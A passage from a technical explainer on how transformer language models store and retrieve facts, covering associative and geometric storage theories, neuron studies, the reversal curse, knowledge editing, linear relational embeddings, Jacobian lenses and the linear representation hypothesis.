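They then transplanted the last position's hidden states from one prompt into another with a different subject and relation. For example, the first prompt might ask for the capital of France and the second for the language of Japan. The model should then answer "Tokyo" if the transplanted states carry only the relation, and "Paris" if they also carry the subject. When the transplant stopped in layers 9 to 17, the model gave the "Tokyo" kind of answer in 88.3% of the capital-city cases. When it continued into layers 18 to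 32, that fell to 3.3%, and the "Paris" kind of answer rose to 94.1%. So for some layers, the model holds something like "capital of" without a country attached. This is better evidence for a stored relation than a high-scoring "Paris" would be, because the same state works with a new subject.

### Facts as pairs of vectors in the weights

The three stages describe the order of events during recall. They don't explain how a matrix can hold thousands of facts, or whether the MLP layers contain the facts themselves or only a procedure for reading them.

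In the older theory, the weights are an associative memory. Give every subject-and-relation pair its own random vector *k* of length one, and every answer its own random vector *v*. The memory is the sum of one matrix for each fact:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top \qquad\text{so}\qquad Wk_j = v_j + \sum_{i\neq j}(k_i\cdot k_j)\,v_i$$

Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the dot products in the last sum are close to zero and $Wk_j$ is close to $v_j$. The vectors need no structure. The key for Miles Davis's instrument doesn't have to resemble the value for "trumpet", because the weights alone connect the two. However, the number of weights has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti showed in 2025 that a one-layer transformer can achieve this proportional scaling with either its attention weights or its MLP weights.

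Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, used this theory to calculate the weights of a fact-storing MLP directly from a list of facts, without any training. The MLP stores facts at the best rate that information theory allows, and it also works inside a transformer block. This shows that an MLP can be such a memory, but leaves open whether training on text produces one.

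### Facts as sums of attributes in the vectors

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory in which the facts are stored in the vectors and the MLP only selects among them. The setup has *N* subjects and *R* relations, such as birthplace and occupation, with a random answer for each subject-relation pair. The answers for all relations come from the same pool of *N* entities, each with its own token.

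In their construction, every possible answer has a code made of 1s and −1s. A subject's embedding is a stack of *R* such codes, one for each relation. If instruments are relation 1 and birthplaces relation 2, the vector for Miles Davis starts with the code for "trumpet", followed by the code for "Alton". The embedding of relation *j* contains only the number *j*. Attention adds the two vectors, and the MLP then computes the following for every block $v_\ell$ in the stack:

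$$[\,v_\ell - 2|j-\ell|\,]_+ - [\,-v_\ell - 2|j-\ell|\,]_+$$

The brackets set negative numbers to zero. In the requested block, ℓ equals *j*, so nothing is subtracted and the code is unchanged. In every other block, the subtracted number is at least 2. Since the code's entries are only 1 or −1, both brackets become zero, and so does the block. The MLP contains no facts, so the same small MLP works for any set of them.

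The theorem states that a one-layer transformer can answer every question correctly with embeddings of dimension

$$d = 6R\log N + 1$$

The proof uses logarithms to base 2. For a million subjects and ten relations, $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000$ is about 19.93, so *d* is about 6 × 10 × 19.93 + 1, or 1,197. (Natural logarithms would give about 830, which the proof doesn't support.) Ten million facts therefore fit in embeddings less than a third as wide as Llama 3's. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 60 dimensions, whereas doubling the number of relations almost doubles *d*.

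Even at this small dimension, a million embeddings of 1,197 numbers each take about 1.2 billion numbers to store. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of parameters is similar to what the associative theory requires. But the model saves computation because it looks up one row of the table instead of multiplying by a huge matrix. The same idea has led developers to build lookup tables into newer models.

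To see what transformers learn in practice, the researchers trained small one-layer models on facts about 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. The models learned every fact once the embeddings had 128 dimensions. The theorem's formula gives 1,153 dimensions for 16 relations, so training found a much more compact solution than the construction in the proof. When the researchers fixed the subject embeddings at random values, which forces the weights to store the facts, the models needed at least 512 dimensions. The required dimension grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the embeddings were trained, and much faster when they were fixed.

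In the most telling experiment, the researchers replaced the facts after training. For each relation, they found a linear map that recovers the answer from a subject's embedding. They then froze the model, drew a new set of random facts, and calculated subject embeddings from which the same maps would recover the new answers. The frozen MLP had never processed these facts, yet it answered a substantial share of the questions correctly. If it had memorised the old pairs, its accuracy would have stayed near chance, as it did in the models with fixed random embeddings.

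The theory also predicts how recall should fail when the vectors are too small. The blocks then have to share dimensions, and the MLP can't separate them cleanly. A model with 48 dimensions answered 59% of questions correctly, and 84% of its errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, such as a birthplace in place of an occupation. With random guessing, that share would be 0.37%. In a model with fixed random embeddings and similar accuracy, the share was 39%.

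### Questions with several steps

"Who is the mother of the wife of *x*?" requires two facts, and the answer to the first determines which second fact the model needs. Ravfogel and colleagues worked out the cost of answering such questions in one pass, without writing anything down. They give two ways to do it:

- The model can look up one fact per layer, using an MLP wide enough for every combination of subject and relation. For a million subjects and ten relations, that means on the order of ten million neurons per layer, compared with about 49,000 in the largest GPT-3.
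- The subject's embedding can contain the answers to all possible chains of questions. With ten relations there are 100 chains of two steps and 1,000 of three. If each answer still took about 120 numbers, the embedding would need roughly 12,000 dimensions for two steps and 120,000 for three.

They also proved a lower bound, so no design can avoid both drawbacks, although the bound is loose for embeddings of intermediate size. Silent multi-step recall is still possible, and researchers have traced it in a deployed model, but supporting it for every possible question takes a lot of resources.

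Written reasoning removes the problem. If the model first writes the name of *x*'s wife, that name becomes a token in the text, and the model looks up its embedding. The embedding contains the wife's attributes, including her mother, so the model only has to answer one-step questions. For *k* steps, a one-layer transformer needs embeddings of dimension proportional to only $R\log N + k$.

In experiments with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions, models that wrote out the intermediate answers were nearly perfect even with four steps and 16 relations. Models that answered directly got much worse as the number of steps and relations grew. The comparison somewhat favours the models that wrote out their reasoning, because their training data included every intermediate answer.

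### How both theories can hold

The idealized version of the second theory can't describe a large language model's embedding table, because the table doesn't have a separate token for each person. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that in real models the sum of attributes may form in the middle layers instead.

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) describes how the geometric theory would fit with the associative theory. The early and middle layers look up the subject's attributes in their weights and add them to its hidden state. The geometric theory describes the resulting state, from which the relation selects one attribute. The trumpet would then be stored permanently in the weights and temporarily in the hidden state at "Davis".

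Measurements on real models fit this combination. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five language models to predict the answer's row in the unembedding matrix from the subject's hidden state. They scored each probe by its average value of 1/rank, where rank is the right answer's position in the probe's ranking. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always ranks the answer second scores 0.5. For facts about people, the average score was 0.44 at the first layer's input and 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually in the second half of the network. Some of the early signal may come from the names themselves, since a first name often indicates gender.

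Ravfogel and colleagues confirmed the selection mechanism by intervention only in their small models. Those models also learned random facts, whereas real facts are often correlated. For example, a person's birthplace is strong evidence of their native language, and a real model could save space by using that correlation.

### What individual neurons contribute

An MLP layer doesn't seem to be a simple key-value memory, with one neuron storing the fact that Miles Davis played the trumpet. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain fact recall neuron by neuron and largely failed. Results like theirs persuaded many researchers to stop studying neurons and instead train separate tools that look for meaningful directions in the hidden states.

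Several studies in 2026 have returned to neurons as a unit of study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations in terms of MLP neurons can be as compact as those from sparse autoencoders, the most common of the trained tools. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the company Goodfire, studied a recent Qwen model with 35 billion weights. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers on each pass raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated.

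*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) is the study that bears most directly on facts. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the hidden state as well as what activates it. They read each neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens, then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

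One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. This output is simple, but the texts that activate the neuron look like a confused mix of computing and religion, and an automatic description of those texts doesn't mention John. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when it was moved to most other layers.

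Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, so a fact is usually spread across many neurons. Those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, which means a researcher can still interpret its parts.

The "John" neuron stores a word that several facts share, not the fact that John wrote a Gospel, because it does the same job for a password cracker. A fact consists of the conditions under which many such neurons become active together. This is closer to Meng and colleagues' view, in which the key is a whole pattern of activations, than to the idea that an MLP stores one memory per neuron.

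### Why stored facts don't behave like a database

A database that contains the triple (Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer) can find it from either name. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that language models often recall such a fact from only one of the names. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time but, given the parent, named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. Because many texts mention famous people, and facts about them appear in both orders, the researchers also trained models on invented facts stated in only one order. Those models did no better than chance when asked in the opposite order.

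The way transformers are trained makes this less surprising. On the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", training adjusts the weights to predict each word from the words before it. This doesn't teach the model to produce "Tom Cruise" from "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", because "Tom Cruise" comes first. Both theories of storage have the same asymmetry. A matrix that turns *k* into *v* doesn't turn *v* into *k*, and storing the mother's name in a person's embedding adds nothing to the mother's own embedding. The limitation applies only to stored facts, and models can easily answer in either direction when the sentence is in the prompt.

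Edited facts are often similarly disconnected from the facts they imply. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested 5,000 edits for such consequences and found that the editing methods often failed to produce them. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, found that edited models could repeat the new fact but did very badly on multi-step questions that depended on it.

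The geometric theory offers a plausible explanation. If a subject's vector has separate parts for its city and its country, changing the city leaves the country unchanged. When Ravfogel and colleagues swapped one attribute in their small models, the answers about the other relations stayed the same. They counted this as a success because it showed clean selection. In a fact editor, the same independence would mean that a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris still places it in the United States.

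Edits can also change more than intended. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) studied this in a two-layer model trained on artificial facts, where causal tracing again pointed to the earlier MLP layer. Editing that layer distorted the representations of entities the researchers had not meant to change, and made recall and reasoning worse more generally.

Deleting facts is no easier. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a companion study by Shone and Dunlap (2026), examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods it tested seemed to hide the knowledge but leave it in the weights.

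### What newer models have changed

The original experiments used GPT-2 and GPT-J, and the roles they found for the MLP and attention layers don't hold for every newer model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared several families. In GPT-type models, the early MLP layers played the key role, as in the standard account. In the Qwen models, factual recall depended more on attention than on the MLP layers. This may be more a change in proportion than a new mechanism, since the attention heads that Geva and colleagues studied already contained some subject-to-attribute mappings.

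The neurons have changed too. Many newer models, including Llama and Qwen, multiply two readings of the hidden state to get a neuron's activation:

$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot h)\,(u_i\cdot h)$$

SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative, so a neuron can either add its output vector or subtract it. The "John" neuron produces "John" by subtracting, and a researcher who looks only at strong positive activations will miss behavior like this. These neurons effectively have two keys each, while a key-value memory of the 2021 kind has one key per neuron.

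Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which is probably the largest practical change. Ravfogel and colleagues cite 2026 experiments by Gekhman and colleagues in which writing out reasoning helped models recall facts from their weights. It also lets a model split a multi-step question into single steps. In principle, the model can also work around a missing reverse link. If asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's child, it can list likely candidates and recall each one's mother, which is the direction it learned.

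## Does a model compute a relation as a linear map?

By the middle layers, the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis" contains many facts about him, and the words "plays the" lead the model to select one of them. The layers that do this contain attention, normalisation and thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the calculation could be very complicated. In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues found that for some relations, multiplying the hidden state by a single matrix and adding a single offset reproduces the calculation well. Later studies have asked why this linear map works for capital cities but not for company bosses, and whether the model relies on anything like it.

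### Deriving the map from the model

For prompts of the form "[musician] plays the", let **s** be the hidden state at the last token of the musician's name after a chosen middle layer. Let **o** be the hidden state at the end of the prompt after the final layer, from which the model predicts the instrument. If the rest of the prompt stays the same, the model's computation from **s** to **o** is a function, **o** = *F*(**s**).

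Close to one particular musician $s_0$, the first derivative gives a linear approximation of *F*:

$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J\,(s - s_0) = Js + \big(F(s_0) - Js_0\big)$$

The matrix *J*, called the Jacobian, records how much each number in **o** changes when each number in **s** changes slightly. The right-hand side is already a matrix times **s** plus an offset, which is the form of a linear relational embedding (LRE). For a single musician this proves nothing, because any smooth function looks linear from close up. The real question is whether the same matrix and offset work for other musicians. Hernandez and colleagues therefore averaged over eight examples of each relation:

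$$W = \frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big)$$

When computing the derivative for each example, they put the other seven facts at the start of the prompt so that the model would give the right kind of answer.

The averaged matrix underestimates how far the output moves. For the four relations they measured, the change in **o** between two subjects was on average 2.5 to 4.3 times what *W* predicted. They connect this with layer normalisation, which discards the overall size of a hidden state. To correct for it, they multiplied *W* by a constant:

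$$o \approx \beta Ws + b$$

Unlike an ordinary probe, the map needs no training, because *W* comes from the model's own derivatives. The paper did choose β and the layer by checking which values worked best, and for GPT-J it set β to 2.25 for every relation.

### Faithfulness and causality

Two tests measure how good the map is. The first, faithfulness, is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model rank the same word first. It compares the map with the model, not with the correct answers, so a map that reproduces the model's mistakes still counts as faithful.

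Causality runs the map backwards. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, the researchers took the output state **o′** that the model produces for the guitarist Cat Stevens and calculated the change in **s** that should lead to it:

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

They added this to the hidden state for Davis, let the remaining layers run as usual, and counted the edit as a success if "guitar" became the top prediction.

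A case with two dimensions and β = 1 shows both directions. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad b = \begin{pmatrix}0\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad s = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

Then *W***s** is (2, 2), and adding the offset gives (2, 1). Suppose this output means "trumpet" and (4, 1) means "guitar". The outputs differ by (2, 0), and dividing by the 2 in the matrix gives Δ**s** = (1, 0). Adding this to **s** gives (2, 2), which the map sends to (4, 1). The map must give this result because the edit was computed by inverting it. The test is whether the real model also switches to "guitar" when given the edited state.

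Real matrices have thousands of directions, and many barely affect the output. If the second entry of *W* were 0.001 instead of 1, inverting *W* would turn an error of 0.1 in **o** into a change of 100 in **s**, so the researchers inverted only the strongest directions of *W*.

### What 47 relations showed

The test set contained 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. Of the relations, 26 were factual, 8 commonsense, 6 linguistic, and 7 biases, such as the gender a model associates with an occupation. The researchers tested only facts the model got right.

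In 48% of the relations, the map gave the model's answer for a majority of subjects. Average faithfulness over all 47 was 59%, compared with 17% when β was zero, which makes the map return the same answer for every subject. Results varied widely:

| Relation (GPT-J) | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| adjective to superlative | 93% | 97% |
| country to capital | 84% | 94% |
| athlete to sport | 78% | 90% |
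| person to occupation | 41% | 55% |

No method that Hernandez and colleagues tried reached more than 6% faithfulness at any layer for the relation from a company to its CEO, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of dozens of companies. The relations with the lowest faithfulness were mostly those whose answers are names of people or companies. The researchers suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly in a single layer. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B, faithfulness was high or low for broadly the same relations as in GPT-J.

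Word-vector analogies suggest an even simpler map, which adds an offset to **s** without using a matrix. This simpler map did clearly worse. As with word vectors, adding an offset preserves every difference between Miles Davis and Louis Armstrong, including irrelevant ones such as their birthplaces. A matrix can send the directions that encode birthplace to zero, and so map both men to "trumpet". It can also convert from the format of a middle layer to that of the final layer.

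Applying an LRE to the subject's token embedding worked poorly, which fits the earlier evidence that the layers have to add the facts first. Ordinary regression on eight examples also did worse. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so *W* has almost 17 million entries, far too many to estimate from eight pairs of states. Each derivative, by contrast, supplies a complete matrix.

How well the map works also depends on the layer. For athletes and their sports, it worked at layers 7 through 17 of GPT-J, but faithfulness fell sharply after that. When the prompt went straight from the name to the sport, without "plays the sport of", faithfulness kept improving in the later layers. The researchers hypothesize that these layers stop describing the subject and start predicting the next word. If that word is "plays", the representation at that position no longer has to include the sport.

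### Does success mean the model uses the map?

Faithfulness and causality were correlated across relations (0.84), and causality was almost always higher. An edit can work even when the map is inaccurate, because it only has to push the state far enough in the right direction. Replacing Davis's hidden state with Cat Stevens's had a similar success rate to the edits across the layers, so the edit seems to recreate much of what the model would have computed for a guitarist.

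This is good evidence that the model's answer depends on the directions in *W*. But *W* summarises the combined effect of many layers on one type of prompt, so the result doesn't show that the matrix itself exists anywhere in the weights. Attention plausibly explains why that effect can be nearly linear. Once the attention shares are fixed, a head multiplies the subject's hidden state by fixed matrices and adds the result at the last position, which is a linear operation. The shares themselves, the normalisation and the later MLP layers are not linear, and some relations may depend on them more than others.

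An LRE can also recover a fact that the model doesn't state. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then had it complete the same statement. It gave the true answer only 2% of the time. When they applied the relation's LRE to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject and decoded the result, a method they call the attribute lens, the true answer ranked first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%. The subject's hidden state can therefore still encode the true answer when the model gives a false one. So even an LRE with good causality on ordinary prompts can decode information that doesn't determine the model's answer on a different prompt.

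### What the matrix and the offset contribute

If *W* represented the relation "capital of", it should work poorly for other relations. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) tested this by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The paper trained its maps on correct answers instead of deriving them from Jacobians. Many of the maps were interchangeable. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait each scored around 65% on the other two. Maps for different relations that end in a country also worked for one another. The paper concludes that the maps extract broad properties, such as "the country connected with this", rather than specific relations.

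Some overlaps had nothing to do with meaning. For example, the map for a word's first letter worked for superlatives, probably because a superlative such as "brightest" often starts with the same token as its adjective, "bright".

Shared properties also make the maps easy to compress. Stored separately, the 47 matrices contain about 788 million numbers. A joint structure with fewer than one million numbers replaced them and still beat eight-example Jacobian maps, which averaged 41%. Predicting new facts is harder than fitting known ones. On new subjects from a larger set of 79 relations, the compressed maps averaged 42%, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common answer. The structure produced good maps for new relations only when these were close to relations in the training set. Arithmetic was an exception, since the structure could generate accurate maps for operations such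 as adding a number it hadn't been trained on.

If the matrix extracts only a broad property, something else must distinguish a country's capital from its largest city, and an experiment by Rohweder and colleagues suggests that it is the offset. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not the largest city, such as Turkey, and for which the language model OLMo-3-7B answered both questions correctly. The LRE for capitals gave the right answer for 12. When they kept its offset but used the matrix from the largest-city relation, it still gave 12 correct capitals. When they combined the largest-city offset with the capital matrix, the number of correct largest cities fell from 12 to 8. The offset alone gave no correct answers.

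The unembedding step may explain how a constant offset can do this. Apart from normalisation, the step is linear, so the scores from the offset and the matrix term add up. The offset can raise the scores of capitals in general, and the matrix term can raise the scores of places connected with Turkey. Ankara's score would then rise from both. This would be the same kind of addition as in the earlier Colosseum example, where separate heads raised the scores of countries and of things connected with the Colosseum. The experiment is small, though, and the LRE failed on almost half of the countries to begin with.

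### How often a fact appears in training

Training data explains part of the difference between relations. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) used the OLMo models, whose training text is public. They searched about two trillion tokens of that text to find every sequence containing both a subject and its object. They then fitted LREs for about two dozen factual relations at eight points during training.

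Causality correlated more strongly with the average number of subject-object co-occurrences (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). It was consistently above 90% once a relation's pairs had co-occurred often enough on average, which was about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. The stage of training made little difference. Relations that passed the threshold early had good maps even while the model was still weak in other respects.

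These thresholds describe three models, and some relations below them also had good maps. The study also measured frequencies without changing them, so another property of common facts could be responsible for the good maps. For example, models recall common facts more accurately, and accuracy correlated with causality at 0.74. But high accuracy doesn't guarantee high causality. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given a few examples, but causality was 44%. A star and its constellation had co-occurred only about 21 times on average. The model evidently recalls these facts in some way that a single linear map doesn't capture.

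Merullo and colleagues also used the quality of the maps to estimate how often words had appeared in training. They built a predictor on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, where its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count for 65% of objects, compared with 42% for a predictor based on GPT-J's accuracy and confidence. Its estimate for the constellation Boötes, however, was 346 times too high.

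In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker correlation of 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness. The figures aren't directly comparable, because their study counted whole documents and measured faithfulness instead of causality. Still, co-occurrence frequency leaves much of the variation unexplained.

### The Jacobian lens

An LRE uses the derivative for one relation. The Jacobian lens averages it over text of all kinds. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

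$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position *t* and every position *t′* from *t* onward. Later positions are included because a hidden state can influence words that the model writes much later. To read a hidden state, the lens multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the usual final steps:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

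The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity, so it can't correct for changes of format between layers. The derivative on a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular use of that word in the prompt. Averaging over prompts is meant to leave only the general tendency.

The basic version of the lens is limited to single tokens, and the lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Like an LRE, it is only a linear approximation, but it omits the offset.

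### Predicting which relations are linear

Rohweder and colleagues used a variant of this lens to ask whether linearity belongs to the relation at all. On OLMo-3-7B, they found the same contrast as in GPT-J. An LRE for capitals agreed with the model 87.5% of the time, and one for people's fathers only 7.5%. (The first figure means 21 of 24 countries, including the ones used to build the map.)

Their entity lens replaces the Jacobian lens's mixed texts with one neutral prompt, "[entity] is known for". They averaged the derivative over eight entities of the same type, such as eight countries. In the main version, they applied it to the difference between the subject's hidden state and those of the eight others:

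$$\mathrm{EL}(s) = \frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i\,(s - s_i)$$

This gives a ranking of words for each subject. Separately, they asked the model for the subject's capital, father or instrument and looked up the position of its answer in that ranking. The median position predicted how faithful the LREs were, even though the lens uses neither the relation nor any of its answers. Over 28 relations, the rank correlation was 0.74, and it stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out any one type of subject.

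The table gives some of the results, with the scores converted to approximate ranks:

| Relation (OLMo-3-7B) | Subjects per answer | LRE faithfulness | Median rank of the answer in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| city to country | 1.3 | 89% | 3 |
| country to capital | 1.0 | 88% | 7 |
| musician to instrument | 85.5 | 89% | 52 |
| landmark to continent | 189.4 | 92% | 270 |
| person to father | 1.0 | 7% | 5,100 |
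| person to university | 1.3 | 59% | 24,000 |
| company to CEO | 1.0 | 5% | 32,000 |

Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a relation is linearly decodable largely when its answer is already prominent in the subject's hidden state. Similarly, people often think of Paris when France is mentioned, even if no one has asked for its capital, but few people are known for their father's name.

The evidence supports this idea, though the strength of the link varies. In six other models the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. The simple logit lens predicted faithfulness better in three of them, though the difference was tiny in one. For Qwen3 8B, the correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on the wording of the neutral prompt. The lens was also much worse at predicting which individual facts fit a relation's map, with a median correlation of only 0.24 within a relation.

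The choice of comparison entities can lower the rank of the correct answer. For French-speaking subjects, the word "French" had a median rank of 47 when the eight comparison people did not speak French, but 665 when all eight did, because the subtraction removed what the French speakers had in common. A version without the subtraction avoids this problem and did about as well overall.

### Small answer sets and misleading first tokens

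Faithfulness can be high partly because a relation has few possible answers. Landmarks and continents score 92%, although the continent isn't prominent in the lens. With so few continents to choose from, a map can be right without extracting much about the particular landmark. Merullo and colleagues left this relation out because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. The 89% for musicians and their instruments is also less impressive than it seems, because the data set has 513 musicians but only six instruments. For relations with very large answer sets, such as fathers, mothers and CEOs, faithfulness is close to zero however the model represents them.

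The standard test also compares only the first token of each answer. When OLMo-3-7B named the university a person attended, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that always produces "University" would be marked correct for all 54 without identifying any institution. In 6 of the 47 relations, more than a quarter of the answers share their first token with another answer.

Another error initially gave the two relations about years a faithfulness of 100%. The tokenizer had split off the space before each year as a separate token, so the test measured only whether the map and the model both predicted a space. After correction, the figures were 74% and 79%. Leaving the error in would have lowered the study's main correlation from 0.74 to 0.42.

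Shared surnames can also cause errors. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens listed "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. In such cases, a map can decode the relation correctly and still give a wrong answer because the model has identified the wrong person.

Some evidence suggests that linearity affects whether models make up answers. A linear map returns an output for any subject, including one that doesn't exist. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) used questions about invented people and things, covering 15 relations. In four models, the more linear a relation was, the more often the model made up an answer instead of declining, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. The paper proposes that this happens because a linear scheme makes a plausible answer easy to produce. A small set of possible answers could also explain the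 correlation, since it makes both guessing and high faithfulness easier.

### What newer probes find

When an LRE fails, the relation may still be linear, because averaging eight derivatives may be a poor way to find the map. Two 2026 studies trained larger probes and found linear structure that the earlier method had missed.

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, worked with whole sentences instead of names. They asked a model about a sentence's tense, language, subjectivity or truth, and recorded the probability *p* of each allowed answer, such as "past", "present" and "future". They then trained a linear probe to produce the same probabilities from the hidden state for the sentence alone, without the question. Its prediction *q* for answer *y* is

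$$q(y \mid s) = \frac{\exp(w_y\cdot s + b_y)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(w_{y'}\cdot s + b_{y'})}$$

Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of $p\log(p/q)$ over the answers, which is zero when the probe's probabilities match the model's. This criterion is stricter than faithfulness because the probe has to reproduce the model's uncertainty as well as its top answer.

For tense in Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence on new sentences was only about 0.02. For both tense and truth, the probe's top answers matched the model's with an F1 score above 0.9, where 1 is perfect, in Llama and in the smaller Gemma 2 2B. An LRE came close to these scores only for truth. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the LREs needed different prompts, and the models strongly favoured one or two answers on some of those prompts.

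A probe can also match a model's probabilities while ignoring the sentence, if the model gives nearly the same probabilities for every sentence. Valer and colleagues measured this similarity across sentences on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemma scored 0.91 for subjectivity, so a good match there is little evidence of linearity. A good match also doesn't mean that the model knows the answer. Llama judged subjectivity slightly less accurately than always guessing the most common label, yet the probe matched its answers with a score of 0.88.

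In the other study, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes to predict the answer's row in the unembedding matrix. This target is harder to predict than the final hidden state, and Hernandez and colleagues had found no linear map to it. The newer probes succeeded with more examples per relation and a training objective that ignores vector length. On a separate set of facts from Wikipedia, they ranked the right token first in 53–55% of cases, compared with 14–18% for always giving the most common answer.

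A more flexible test can also find linearity too easily. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara, 2026) reports zero error for word-form relations, such as singular to plural, in three sets of embeddings. The test combined the two words of each pair into one vector of at least 600 numbers, but used only about 100 to 200 pairs per relation. With more dimensions than pairs, a matrix could probably fit an arbitrary one-to-one pairing of words just as well, and the paper reports no test on new pairs.

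Better probes therefore give stronger evidence that information is present in linear form, but they don't establish that the model uses it. Neither Valer and colleagues nor Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether it does by editing hidden states in pretrained models.

In an earlier study, *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) inverted LREs to obtain a direction for each concept, such as "located in France". They used the directions both to classify subjects and to edit them, for example by subtracting "located in England" from the hidden states for London and adding "located in France". An edit succeeded if the new answer became more probable than the old one. In Llama 2 7B, directions from a standard trained classifier classified subjects correctly 73% of the time, and 69% of edits with them succeeded. Directions from LREs built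 in the original way had a similar accuracy of 74%, but 78% of their edits succeeded. Using an earlier layer and all of the answer's tokens raised accuracy to 81% but left the success rate of edits at 78%.

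## What shapes do groups of related concepts form?

A linear relational embedding connects one concept to another, such as a country to its capital. Researchers have also studied groups of related concepts, such as kinds of animals or the months of the year, and found that the vectors for these concepts form regular shapes. Much of this work starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in their vector space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted five papers using the term by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025, though those papers don't all mean the same thing by it.

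### Three versions of the hypothesis

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three versions. For the concept of gender, they are:

- **Direction:** the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read from the hidden state whether the next word will be masculine or feminine.
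- **Intervention:** adding a certain vector to the hidden state changes the gender of the next word but nothing else, such as its language.

The paper works out how these are related at the very end of a model. Let λ be the final hidden state and γ(*y*) the row of the unembedding matrix for word *y*. The probability of *y* is proportional to exp(λ · γ(*y*)), so

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

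If the steps for all gender pairs are parallel, one direction serves as a probe for all of them, so the first version implies the second.

Changing one concept in the hidden state usually requires adding a different vector from that concept's own step. Suppose that in a two-dimensional model, the gender step is (1, 0) and the step from English to French is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but also those of the French "roi" over "king" by 1. Changing gender alone requires adding (1, −1), whose dot product is 1 with the gender step and 0 with the language step.

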